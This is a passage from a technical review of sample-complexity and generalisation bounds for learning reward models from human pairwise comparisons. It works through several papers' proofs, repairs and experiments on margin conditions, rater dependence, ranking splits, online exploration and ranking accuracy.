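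The theorem therefore shows that a suitable sequence of networks eventually learns the reward, but its formulas can't be used to design a network. It applies even less directly to language models, because the list of responses would have to include every possible text, and the bound grows with the square root of its length.

### From errors in the reward to regret

A small excess loss implies small errors in the scores only under conditions on the preference model and on which responses people compared. Let E be the squared error of the fitted scores, summed over responses and averaged over prompts. If those conditions hold, the remaining step is to convert E into regret.

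An inaccurate reward model can still choose the right response if the best one is far ahead of the others. Luo and colleagues express this with a *margin condition*. For any t below 1/2, they assume that the best response beats a given alternative with probability at most 1/2 + t on no more than a fraction

c · t^(α/(1 − α))

of prompts, where c is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. A larger α means fewer close calls. For the Bradley–Terry model, the same condition then holds for gaps in true reward, with a different constant, because the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4.

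Their proof picks a threshold t and separates the prompts into two groups. Where the gap between the best response and the runner-up is at most t, a wrong choice costs at most t. The margin condition limits how many such prompts there are, so they contribute at most a constant times t^(1/(1 − α)). Where the gap is larger than t, a wrong choice requires errors in the scores that add up to more than t. By Markov's inequality, that happens on at most a constant times E/t² of prompts, and each mistake costs at most a constant. The best threshold makes the two contributions equal, which gives

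regret ≤ constant × E^(1/(3 − 2α)).

Without the margin condition, the same method gives an exponent of 1/3. With α close to 1, the exponent approaches 1.

The gain from clear preferences is smaller than it looks, because the starting point of 1/3 is needlessly weak. Suppose the network scores response b above the truly best response a. The true reward lost by choosing b can't exceed the error in a's score plus the error in b's score, since otherwise the network would have ranked them correctly. Averaging over prompts gives regret ≤ √2 · E^(1/2) without any margin condition. The theorem of Luo and colleagues improves on this bound only when α is above 1/2.

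For many rewards, α can't be above 1/2. Suppose the true reward changes at a bounded rate, prompts are spread over the whole input space, and different responses are best for different prompts. The gap between the rewards of a and b must then pass through zero somewhere between a region where a is best and a region where b is best. Because the gap changes at a bounded rate, the prompts with a gap below t form a band whose width is at least proportional to t. The fraction of prompts in this band is also at least proportional to t, which rules out any α above 1/2. A larger α is possible only if there are no prompts between the regions, or if one response is always best.

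The margin condition does help if we sort the mistakes by how much reward they lose, instead of sorting the prompts by their gaps. Mistakes that lose at most t can occur only on prompts with a gap of at most t, so they still contribute at most a constant times t^(1/(1 − α)). A mistake that loses more than t requires a total error e greater than t, and its loss is at most e, which is less than e²/t, so these mistakes together contribute at most 2E/t. Setting the two contributions equal gives a bound proportional to E^(1/(2 − α)), whose exponent is never below 1/2.

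Sorting mistakes by how much worse the chosen response is than the best one also closes a gap in the original proof. With three or more responses, the best two may be close while the network picks a third that is more than t worse than the best.

| α | Exponent in Luo and colleagues | Extra data to halve the regret | Exponent when sorting by cost | Extra data to halve the regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
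| 0 | 1/3 | 69 billion times | 1/2 | 17 million times |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 17 million times | 2/3 | 262,000 times |
| close to 1 | close to 1 | about 4,100 times | close to 1 | about 4,100 times |

The table uses the rate n^(−1/12) for E, which corresponds to d = 10 and β = 1, and ignores logarithms. Better use of the margin condition saves far more data than any improvement in the constants could, but the required sample sizes are still impractically large because the input dimension contributes a factor of 12 to the exponent.

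### What the experiments test

Luo and colleagues ran simulations with a known true reward. They drew prompts uniformly from a 10-dimensional cube. One response had reward 2 sin(4⟨w, φ(s)⟩), where φ takes the sine of each coordinate of the prompt s and w is a random vector, and the other had the negative of that reward. They generated choices from the Bradley–Terry model and from a similar model that uses the normal distribution.

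The first experiment varied network width from 4 to 4,096 and depth from 3 to 13, with 16,384 comparisons for training, 8,192 for validation and 50 repetitions of each configuration. (The paper gives a maximum of about 20 million weights, but 13 layers of width 4,096 would have closer to 200 million.) Regret fell and then rose as networks grew, and a broad range of architectures did almost equally well. This agrees with the predicted trade-off between approximation error and sampling error. But all these networks are very far from the size that the theorem prescribes, so the experiment supports the general shape of the trade-off without testing the formulas.

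The second experiment used the network of depth 4 and width 64. Luo and colleagues made a fraction m of the comparisons ambiguous, between 10% and 80%, by replacing the true preference probability with a random number between 0.4 and 0.6. In the plots, regret on clean test data becomes higher and more variable as m increases. The same pattern appeared with two other families of reward functions.

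The experiment doesn't vary α, although Luo and colleagues take its results as support for the margin condition. The replacement probabilities average 1/2 regardless of which response is better, so mixing them in multiplies every preference's distance from 1/2 by 1 − m, on average. At m = 0.8, a preference of 90% becomes 58%. The fraction of close calls rises, which increases the constant c, but the fraction still grows with t at the same rate. α is 1/2 at every noise level because the sine function crosses zero at a steady slope. The experiment shows that noisy labels make a reward harder to learn from a given number of comparisons. Testing the exponent would require changing how often the true rewards are nearly tied.

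### A net that leaves out the trained weights

Wang and colleagues want one language model to serve people with opposing preferences, such as taking risks and avoiding them. Their model receives a prompt and a description of a preference, which it encodes as a vector v. They train it to imitate example answers, without a separate reward model, and each update pairs the same scenario with two conflicting preferences.

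Their theoretical result concerns preferences that never appeared in training. Suppose that a user's possible preferences form a bounded set, that a δ-net covers this set, and that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and is L-Lipschitz in v. Then, with probability at least 1 − η, the population loss at *every* preference is at most

largest empirical loss at a net point + Lδ + √(log(2N(δ)/η)/(2n)),

with n samples at each net point. The Lipschitz term appears only once because the bound never returns from the net point to an empirical loss at v.

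The derivation holds the model's weights θ fixed. It takes a union bound over preferences only and applies Hoeffding's inequality at each net point to the losses of this single θ. That is correct if the n samples played no part in choosing θ. But Wang and colleagues use the result to explain how training on a few preferences carries over to others, and neither the statement nor the derivation requires samples separate from the training data. If θ was fitted to those same samples, Hoeffding's inequality fails for the same reason it did for the luckiest of the thousand worthless reward models. A finer net of preferences wouldn't help, because the derivation lacks a union bound over weights.

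There are two ways to repair the proof, one much easier than the other. The easier way is to collect fresh samples after training. The paper's dataset of value conflicts has scoring instructions for eight preferences, in four opposing pairs. To bring the square-root term down to 0.1 with 95% probability for eight net points, about 290 fresh examples per preference are enough, or roughly 2,300 in total. The dataset has 4,652 entries, and training used only about 1,000 examples, so enough remain.

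Covering the weights too would repair the argument, but it would require far more examples. Wang and colleagues trained low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to a frozen model. With their settings, the adapters for Llama 3.1 8B contain about 6.8 million trainable numbers. Even if the logarithm of the covering number were only 1 per trainable number, the square-root term with 1,000 examples would be 58, for a loss that can't exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 340 million examples at each net point.

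Fresh samples don't fix another problem, which Wang and colleagues partly acknowledge in a footnote. When the proof moves from v to its nearest net point, it changes the preference given to the model but keeps the distribution of correct answers fixed. They respond that their scenarios are the same for all preferences, but conflicting preferences require different answers to the same scenario. For a loss between 0 and 1, the missing term can be as large as the total variation distance between the two answer distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. For two preferences that always require different answers, this distance is 1 and the bound is vacuous. The proof needs to assume that correct answers change gradually with the preference.

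The bound gives sensible advice about data collection, which is to choose training preferences so that every part of the user's range is close to at least one of them. The paper also states that training on conflicting pairs gives a strictly tighter bound than training on single preferences. One reason it gives is that two opposing preferences cover the line between them to within half its length, but any two points do this, whether training uses them together or one at a time. The other reason is that paired training reduces L, which the paper supports with an intuitive argument instead of a derivation. The model's measured accuracies, which reach 96.67% on multiple-choice questions, do not depend on the proof.

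### When leaving something out is correct

Liu and colleagues also fix the policy that generates the data in their proof. This is legitimate here because each step of their algorithm uses the current policy to produce a new batch of runs before fitting the reward adjustment to that batch. The policy therefore doesn't depend on the new data, and the net covers the parameters that do. To make the guarantee hold at all I steps of training, they would need another union bound, which would add only log I inside the square root.

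The adjustment is a *potential-based shaping* term, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s'. Φ is any function of the state, and γ, the discount on future rewards, is below 1. Adding this term doesn't change which policies are better than others. Many different rewards are therefore equivalent, and Liu and colleagues fit Φ to pick out one standard representative. They want to know how far a Φ fitted to a finite batch can be from the ideal one.

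To turn the √(p log n/n) bound on the excess loss into a bound on the parameters, they assume that the population loss is strongly convex, meaning that it rises by at least (m/2) times the squared distance from its minimum, for some m > 0. The parameter error is then at most √(2/m) times the square root of the excess loss, so it is of order (p log n/n)^(1/4). Halving that error takes about 16 times as much data. The effect on a policy's total reward can be larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 in their experiments.

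They suggest using larger batches to control the error. The rate supports this as a general rule but is little help in choosing a batch size. The main text leaves p out of the rate, although the appendix includes it. Their networks for Φ have two layers of 256 units, so the connections between those layers alone account for 65,536 parameters, and p^(1/4) is at least 16.

Strong convexity is a more serious obstacle because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, it needn't hold for neural networks. Their experiments add a penalty on the squared size of the parameters with weight 0.0001, partly to meet this condition, but a penalty that small doesn't generally make a network's loss convex. Even if the loss were already convex and the penalty supplied all the strong convexity, √(2/m) would be about 141.

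### A guarantee that only says "eventually"

The proof in *Users as Annotators* needs uniform convergence because its algorithm uses all values of a user's attentiveness between 0 and 1, rather than a single estimate. It weights each value by how well it explains that user's choices, then uses the results to estimate how attentiveness varies across the population. The likelihoods must therefore be accurate at every attentiveness level for all users at once.

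That calls for a union bound over users as well as over the net. At this point the paper cites its single-user result, which gives a rate but no usable failure probability. An earlier lemma in the same appendix gives one, so the repair needs no new argument. In the earlier example with 50 comparisons per user, making the bound hold for 400 users simultaneously raises it from 0.31 to 0.41. The proof requires that the number of users grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of comparisons per user. The final theorem should state this condition but omits it.

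Like the uniform law of large numbers, the theorem applies only in the limit of unlimited data. It also doesn't show that discarding inattentive users produces a better language model.

The evidence for that is experimental. The researchers simulated 400 users with 30 to 50 comparisons each and trained models by direct preference optimisation, which fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. They then used a reward model to judge the results. Filtering out inattentive users raised the trained model's win rate against its starting point from 63% to 67% in one setting and from 51% to 52% in another.

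## What if the comparisons are not independent?

Hoeffding's inequality applies to independent comparisons, but the comparisons in preference datasets are rarely independent. One rater may judge hundreds of pairs, and that person's tastes affect every judgement. Engineers sometimes ask raters to rank several responses, then split the ranking into pairs that share responses. If people judge responses during training, their earlier answers influence which pairs they see next.

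The repairs for dependence change the inequality that the proof applies at each net point, but not the net, which depends only on the parameter set.

### The same people answer many questions

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) analyses data from m raters drawn independently from a population. Each rater judges k comparisons, for a total of n = mk. The paper caps the log loss and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1.

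If a reward model scores long answers highly, a rater who dislikes them will repeatedly disagree with its rankings, so the losses on that rater's comparisons tend to be high together. The average losses of different raters are still independent. Barreto and colleagues therefore treat each rater's average as a single observation, which leaves m independent observations instead of n.

Let W be the variance of the loss among one rater's comparisons, averaged over raters, and let V be the variance between raters' expected losses. A rater's average over k comparisons then has variance W/k + V. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the range, gives the paper's Proposition 1. For one model fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − η,

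|L̂ − L| ≤ (1/(3m)) [ g + √( g² + 18gm(W/k + V) ) ], where g = log(2/η).

More comparisons per rater reduce only the W term. Suppose W = 0.04, V = 0.01, η = 0.05 and the budget is 10,000 comparisons:

| Raters | Comparisons each | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.273 |

Even if each of the 100 raters answered infinitely many questions, the bound would fall only from 0.0426 to 0.0421. The remaining 0.0421 comes from having sampled only 100 people.

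The average loss over 100 raters with 100 comparisons each has the same variance as an average over about 481 independent comparisons. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all 10,000 comparisons as if they were independent would give a bound of 0.014. By the normal approximation, the true gap would exceed this bound about 18% of the time, rather than at most 5%.

For a fixed budget, the bound is smallest when each rater makes only one comparison. Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always feasible, because it requires recruiting as many raters as there are comparisons.

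### Adding the net

Proposition 2 extends the result to a fitted model. It covers the set of possible losses with a net of radius α, so every model has a net point whose loss is within α of the model's own loss on every comparison. If the loss is Λ-Lipschitz in the parameters, a δ-net of the parameters gives such a cover with α = Λδ. The rest of the argument is unchanged, except that log(2N/η) replaces g, where N is the number of points in the net.

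(The main text takes W and V from the model whose loss varies most on a single comparison. The proof needs the model with the largest W/k + V, which can be a different one.)

For the linear reward model with 4,096 parameters, the number of raters becomes the main constraint. We divide the loss by 2 so that its range has width 1, set δ = 0.001, and assume the variances above are the largest in the class. With ten million comparisons from ten million people, the bound on the uniform deviation is 0.021. With the same number of comparisons from 10,000 people, the bound is 2.1, which is useless because the deviation cannot exceed 1. Reducing the sampling term to 0.1 would take about 270,000 raters, no matter how many comparisons each one made.

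Part of this is an artefact of treating a rater's whole record as one observation. Given the raters, all n comparisons are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality with the full n bounds how far the average loss differs from the average of the raters' own expected losses. A second application, with m observations, bounds how far that average differs from the population's expected loss. This second bound is proportional to the range of the raters' expected losses, which can be much smaller than 1. If that range is 0.2, the smallest possible when V = 0.01, the total bound for 10,000 raters falls from 2.1 to 0.29. The number of raters must still grow in proportion to the number of parameters.

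Barreto and colleagues also give a cover size that assumes nothing about the model. For a set H of users, X of prompts and Y of responses, it is at most

(1/α)^(|H| |X| |Y|²).

The proof chooses a separate loss value from a grid for every user, prompt and pair of responses, so the cover size grows exponentially with the number of these combinations. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10^30 possible ten-word responses, and therefore 10^60 ordered pairs for each user and prompt. The logarithm of the cover size is proportional to the number of combinations, so the bound would need a comparable number of raters. A class this large includes models whose answer to one comparison has no bearing on any other, so it can't support a guarantee about unseen comparisons. A useful bound has to restrict the class, for example by covering a limited number of parameters.

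### Reward models that distinguish between people

Comparisons from one rater are dependent because people differ, and an ordinary reward model ignores those differences. If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other, a model that always picks the first gives 49% of them the response they like less. A model that takes the person's identity as input can do better. It may also reduce V, because it can avoid doing badly on every comparison by someone with minority tastes, but it requires a larger cover.

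In the *reward-feature model* of Barreto and colleagues, a shared network computes features φ(x, y) and each user h has a weight vector w_h, so the reward for that user is ⟨φ(x, y), w_h⟩. Adapting the model to a new user requires fitting only w_h, with the features frozen, as in the linear reward model.

To apply Proposition 2 to new users, the paper treats the fitting of w_h as part of the model, so the net has to cover only the shared network. But one of the paper's main configurations has 32 features and fits w_h to 30 comparisons. Unless the 30 feature differences are linearly dependent, some w_h classifies all the comparisons correctly, and scaling it up always lowers the log loss, so the minimiser that the theory requires doesn't exist. A penalty on the length of w_h would fix this.

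The main experiments used Gemma 1.1 2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, and the 60,829 training comparisons in a version of the UltraFeedback dataset. Each simulated rater either liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a response, such as its length or its proportion of adverbs, so there were 8,192 possible raters. By default, 60 raters labelled the training data, and the researchers measured accuracy on 500 others.

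| Model | Comparisons from each new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | none used | 62.6% |
| Ordinary model with a refitted last layer | 10 | 62.9% |
| Reward-feature model, 32 features | 1 | 54.8% |
| Same | 10 | 70.5% |
| Same | 30 | 76.6% |
| Same | 90 | 79.0% |

The figure for 30 comparisons is imprecise, with a 99% confidence interval of almost 8 points either way. Refitting the last layer of the ordinary model hardly helped, which suggests that its features had lost the information about how people differ. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two general-purpose models from 2024, did no better than chance when given ten of the user's comparisons in the prompt.

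Existing reward models also served as stand-ins for groups of real people, eight on the UltraFeedback dataset and ten on PersonalLLM. Each was held out in turn as the new user. The reward-feature model matched or beat the ordinary one in most cases.

Accuracy also rose as the number of raters grew from 20 to 100, and Barreto and colleagues report that this agrees with their theory. But they lengthened training in proportion, so each rater labelled about as many comparisons as before and the total data grew fivefold. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether many raters are better than few for a fixed total number of comparisons. The simulated raters also judged the same pool of responses, while the proof assumes that each rater receives freshly drawn ones. Sharing prompts makes the raters' average losses dependent, and the bound would need another term for the limited number of prompts.

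Modelling differences between people doesn't by itself make the comparisons independent. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let a rater's reliability depend on characteristics such as age, but assume that all n records are independent draws. If one person supplies many records, they all share that person's characteristics.

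### Rankings split into pairs

A person who ranks K responses produces K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for K = 4 and 36 for K = 9. These comparisons are not independent, because if A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, and the third comparison adds nothing to the first two. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking of them contains at most 18.5 bits of information, while 36 independent choices could contain 36 bits.

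*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares two ways to fit a reward to rankings. Both assume the Plackett–Luce model, in which a person picks a favourite with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then picks from the rest in the same way until none are left. One method maximises the probability of the whole ranking. The other, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, splits the ranking into pairs and fits the Bradley–Terry model as if the pairs were independent.

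Under Plackett–Luce, each pair in a ranking, taken alone, follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same rewards, so splitting rankings into pairs leaves the true reward as a minimiser of the expected loss. The covering argument still works if we treat the average loss over all pairs in one ranking as a single observation. This average has the same range as the loss on a single pair, and different rankings are independent, so n becomes the number of rankings. With K = 9 responses per ranking, the sampling term is six times what it would be if all 36 pairs were independent observations.

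This ignores some of the information in a ranking. Adding independent Gumbel noise to each response's reward and sorting the results gives a Plackett–Luce ranking, whose pairwise comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model. Pairs with no response in common involve different noise terms, so their outcomes are independent given the prompt and responses. The 36 pairs from nine responses can be divided into nine groups of four, with no response repeated within a group. Averaging over the groups shows that, with n prompts, the randomness in the choices contributes only as much error as it would with 4n independent comparisons. The error from sampling prompts does not shrink in this way, because all 36 pairs share one prompt.

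Zhu and colleagues bound the error in the estimated reward parameters for the full ranking (Theorem 4.1) and the pairwise split (Theorem 4.2). Both bounds fall as √(d/n), but the full-ranking bound has an extra factor of K² and grows faster with the reward's range. If the features and parameters have length at most 1 and the unspecified constants are equal, the full-ranking bound is 464 times larger at K = 9.

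That comparison is misleading. Theorem 4.3 gives the exact variance of both estimates in the limit of large n, and the full ranking has the smaller variance. That variance is the inverse of the Fisher information, the smallest a well-behaved estimator can have in this limit. The variance of the pairwise estimate includes the correlations between pairs from the same ranking. Zhu and colleagues conclude that their bound for the full ranking is probably loose.

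We can work out the size of the difference when all K responses are equally good:

| K | Pairs | Value of the pairwise split, in independent comparisons | Value of the full ranking | Extra variance from splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 6% |
| 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 14% |

Splitting a ranking therefore wastes little data, at least in this case. Treating the pairs as independent when calculating confidence intervals is a more serious mistake, because the true variance is (K + 1)/3 times the variance calculated under that assumption. For K = 9, the intervals should be about 1.8 times as wide.

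Zhu and colleagues also ran simulations with three random features and between 10 and 500 rankings. Both estimates converged, but the full-ranking estimate had a smaller error than the pairwise one, and the gap was wider for K = 9 than for K = 4. The simulated people followed the Plackett–Luce model exactly, which real people may not do. The full-ranking method relies on that model for the entire ranking, whereas the pairwise method needs only the Bradley–Terry formula to hold for each pair.

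### Comparisons chosen during training

In online learning from human feedback, the current language model generates the next responses for people to compare. Each comparison therefore depends on the results of earlier ones, so there may be no independent blocks to average over.

The proof can instead use a *martingale*, a running total whose next step has an expected value of zero given everything so far. For a fixed θ, subtract from each loss its expected value given the past. The differences add up to a martingale, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives

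P( |(1/n) Σ (ℓ_θ(z_i) − E[ℓ_θ(z_i) | past])| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²/M²).

This is the same limit as Hoeffding's, so the union bound and the Lipschitz step work unchanged. The linear reward model's bound for ten million comparisons is still 0.083, but it now applies to the average expected loss on the kinds of comparison that the algorithm selected, rather than to the population loss. If the algorithm rarely tries a certain response, the model's errors on that response barely affect this average.

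Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use a finer version. They study a single prompt with A possible responses, so a reward model is just a table of A numbers between 0 and r_max. For a fixed table r, let S be the total expected extra log loss from predicting the comparisons with r instead of the true reward. Freedman's inequality, the martingale counterpart of Bernstein's, limits the random error in the measured extra loss to a multiple of

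√( S r_max log(1/η) ) + r_max log(1/η),

apart from a log log term. Because √(ab) is at most (a + b)/2, this is no more than S/2 plus a constant times r_max log(1/η). A bad table has a large S and may have a large random error, but the error can hide only half of S.

A net then extends this to all tables. It has at most (2r_max/ε)^A points, where two tables are within ε if no entry differs by more than ε. Li and Yan set ε = Ar_max/T for T rounds of comparison, so the logarithm of the net's size is at most A log(2T/A), or 760 for 100 responses and 100,000 rounds. They conclude that no table can fit the data better than the true reward by more than order A r_max log T in total log loss. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality would allow an advantage that grows like √T. (One Lipschitz bound in the proof omits a factor of T, but the next step leaves enough room for it.)

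They also show that an algorithm can satisfy such a bound and still learn the wrong thing. In their example, one response has reward 1 and two have reward 0. An earlier algorithm, VPO, draws both responses in each comparison from its current policy and favours responses whose advantage over a fixed baseline is uncertain. If the first comparison leaves out the best response, VPO concentrates on the other two. Comparing those with each other gives no information about the best one, so the uncertainty that led VPO to favour them never shrinks.

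If r_max = 1 and the penalty for departing from the original language model is β = 0.1, then with probability at least 16%, VPO stays at least 0.5 below the best achievable value of its objective from the second round until at least round 11,013. The net argument still holds, because it covers only the comparisons that VPO makes.

Li and Yan compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, which targets the differences that remain uncertain. If the original model does not badly underweight the responses that people prefer, the total regret is of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), or about T^0.52 for β = 0.1. The other factors grow only polynomially with the number of responses and the reward range, but the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length.

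When a preference model uses features instead of a table, its number of parameters doesn't depend on the number of responses. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses features to model preferences that can form cycles, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No scalar reward can represent a cycle, so the paper models the preference probability as a function of φ(x, y)ᵀ Θ φ(x, y'), where Θ is a d × d matrix that changes sign when transposed. With d = 4,096, such a matrix has about 8.4 million free entries, but only 8,189 degrees of freedom if its rank is 2. The logarithm of a net's size is roughly proportional to the number of degrees of freedom, so for low-rank matrices it grows like d times the rank instead of d².

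Lee and colleagues analyse two algorithms. The first updates its estimate after every round and doesn't exploit low rank. Its regret grows only as (log T)², but with a factor of at least d⁵. The proof uses Freedman's inequality in a different step here. It has to bound the total *expected* uncertainty about the chosen comparisons, but the standard lemma bounds the total for the comparisons that actually occurred. Freedman's inequality limits the difference to a fraction of the expected total plus a small term, so the proof can subtract that fraction from both sides.

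The second algorithm avoids most of the dependence between comparisons. It collects comparisons with a fixed exploration policy, fits a low-rank matrix once and then stops learning. The comparisons in the first phase are independent, so analyzing them requires no martingale argument. The regret grows faster, as √T or T^(2/3) depending on the length of that phase, but its explicit dependence on d is only logarithmic. The dimension still matters because exploration must cover every direction in feature space, and no policy can give each of d directions more than 1/d of the weight. As a result, the theorem applies only when T is at least of order d⁵, about 10^18 rounds for d = 4,096.

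## Does a small gap in loss mean the reward has been learned?

A bound on the uniform deviation limits the excess loss, which is how much worse the fitted model predicts people's choices than the best model does. But reinforcement learning uses the model's scores, and two reward models can predict choices almost equally well while giving quite different scores. We need to know how large the errors in the scores can be when the excess loss is small.

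Suppose at first that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with some true reward r*, and that one parameter in the class gives exactly r*.

### From excess loss to errors in margins

Take a single comparison with true margin u* and fitted margin u, and write p = σ(u*) and q = σ(u). The expected loss of the fitted model is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is smallest when q = p. Subtracting that minimum leaves

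KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The excess loss is its average over comparisons. For the two emails, whose true margin was 1, a model that scores both equally has a divergence of 0.693 − 0.582 = 0.111.

As a function of u, the expected loss has slope σ(u) − p, which is zero at u*. Its second derivative is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), the slope of the sigmoid. On [−A, A] the sigmoid is flattest at the two ends, and we call its slope there 1/κ. By Taylor's theorem, the expected loss at u is then at least (u − u*)²/(2κ) above its minimum. Averaging over comparisons gives

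**mean squared error in margins ≤ 2κ × excess loss, where κ = 2 + e^A + e^(−A).**

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, use the same step, though they bound the uniform deviation without a net. The curvature constant κ grows exponentially with the range of the margins:

| A | κ | Root-mean-square margin error allowed by an excess loss of 0.01 | Largest possible error |
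|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5 | 0.44 | 4 |
| 5 | 150 | 1.7 | 10 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 21 | 20 |

For the linear reward model, ten million comparisons limited the uniform deviation to 0.083 and so the excess loss to 0.166. With A = 2, the root-mean-square margin error is then at most √(2 × 9.52 × 0.166) = 1.8. A model that scores every response equally needs no data and has an error of at most 2. The tighter limit of 0.084 on the excess loss, which uses the net only at θ̂, gives an error bound of 1.3. Reducing that bound to 0.5 would take about 500 million comparisons. If margins can reach 10, the bound for ten million comparisons is 197, although no error can exceed 20.

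The conversion also slows the rate. The covering argument bounds the excess loss at order n^(−1/2), ignoring logarithms, so it bounds the root-mean-square margin error only at order n^(−1/4), and halving that bound takes 16 times as much data. This is a weakness of the proof, since Zhu and colleagues get n^(−1/2) for linear rewards by a different argument. Kim and colleagues show that no method that learns from a fixed dataset can improve on that order in the worst case.

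The factor κ is harder to remove. In 10,000 comparisons of the same two responses, the better one loses 0.45 times on average if its margin is 10 and 1.2 times if its margin is 9, so even that many comparisons barely distinguish the two margins. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) accordingly argues that a factor of √κ is unavoidable in guarantees about rewards. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) avoids the exponential growth for a learner that chooses its own comparisons. Such a learner only has to find good responses, and it can compare them with close rivals, where the sigmoid is steep.

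### Which differences the comparisons determine

Comparisons determine scores only up to a constant, so the inequality bounds errors in margins. It averages these errors only over the kinds of comparison in the dataset. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that if people compare poems with poems and programs with programs, but never poems with programs, the data give no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

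Even the scale of the reward depends on an assumption, because the Bradley–Terry model fixes how noisy people's judgements are. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets the noise differ between responses. Multiplying all the rewards and noise levels by the same number then leaves every choice probability unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine the scale.

Errors can also build up between responses that people never compare directly. Suppose people compare each of 16 responses only with its neighbours in a list, and the fitted model underestimates every margin between neighbours by 0.1. The root-mean-square error on those comparisons is 0.1. But the margin between the first and last responses is 1.5 too small, and for two responses drawn at random the root-mean-square error is 0.65.

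Pukdee and colleagues measure this effect with a quantity they call *connectivity*, written λ. It is the smallest value, over all pairs of reward models in the class, of a ratio. The numerator is the mean squared difference between the two models' margins on the training comparisons, and the denominator is the variance, across test responses, of the difference between their scores. The mean squared margin error on random test pairs is at most 2/λ times the error on the training comparisons. When each response has its own score, 2/λ is 49 for the list of 16, but 0.94 if people compare all pairs equally often.

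For a linear reward, connectivity depends on the feature-space direction in which the training pairs differ least, relative to the test responses. Zhu and colleagues avoid this dependence by weighting parameter errors by the data. Their measure equals the root-mean-square margin error on the collected comparisons, so it excludes errors in directions in which the compared responses don't differ.

In simulations with 16 items and a known reward, Pukdee and colleagues varied how they drew the rejected responses. Drawing them almost entirely from the best or the worst items reduced connectivity from 3.3 to below 0.04, and accuracy was poor. But high connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy. Spacing the rewards evenly without changing their order improved accuracy, mostly when data were scarce, because a moderate error is less likely to reverse a large margin.

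They also ran a test on real data that closely resembles the running example. They fitted four linear reward models on the frozen 4,096-dimensional embeddings of Llama 3.1 8B, each using 10,000 comparisons from a different dataset. They then tested all four on comparisons from UltraFeedback that another reward model had labelled.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
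| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that good accuracy requires both large margins and high connectivity. However, they base this on only four datasets, and HH-RLHF has about four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF but no better accuracy. The connectivity figures also look unreliable. Under the paper's definition for this test, connectivity is 1 when training and test comparisons have the same distribution, but UltraFeedback measured against itself gives 0.0009. This is probably because 10,000 comparisons are too few to estimate the smallest of 4,096 eigenvalues. If correct, a connectivity of 0.0009 would multiply the bound on the squared error by more than 1,000.

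### Ranking responses correctly

A wrong margin still ranks two responses correctly if it has the right sign. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, bound the accuracy lost through wrong signs. Accuracy here is the share of people's choices that the model predicts, with half credit for ties. (They study language models fitted directly to comparisons, but this result holds for any predictor of pairwise choices.)

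If a model favours the wrong response in a comparison, it loses |2p − 1| in accuracy. Since q is then on the other side of 1/2 from p, this loss is at most 2|p − q|. Pinsker's inequality gives |p − q| ≤ √(KL/2), and averaging over comparisons gives

**lost accuracy ≤ √(2 × excess loss).**

This inequality doesn't contain κ, so it doesn't weaken as the range of rewards grows. It also holds without the Bradley–Terry assumption if we measure excess loss relative to the best possible predictor.

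The inequality is nearly exact when preferences are weak. Suppose people prefer one response 55% of the time in every comparison and the model gives that response a probability just below 50%. The excess loss is only 0.005, but accuracy falls from 55% to 45%, the full ten points the inequality allows.

For the linear reward model with ten million comparisons, an excess loss of 0.084 allows accuracy to fall 41 points below the best possible. Random guessing falls at most 38 points below it, because with margins of at most 2 even a perfect model can't predict more than 88.1% of choices correctly. The bound therefore doesn't show that the model beats guessing. The covering argument needs nearly 4 billion comparisons to guarantee accuracy within ten points of the best possible.

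Pukdee and colleagues instead bound accuracy through margins. A model ranks a pair correctly whenever its margin error is smaller than the true margin. If all true margins are at least 1, Markov's inequality shows that the share of misranked pairs is at most the mean squared margin error. This guarantees a share below 10% only if the excess loss is below 0.005 when A = 2, or below about 0.000002 when A = 10. A direct argument gives a better bound. Every misranked pair with a true margin of at least 1 has a KL divergence of at least 0.111, so an excess loss of 0.011 is enough for any A. The margin bound is useful when the test comparisons differ from the training comparisons, because connectivity converts squared margin errors from one to the other.

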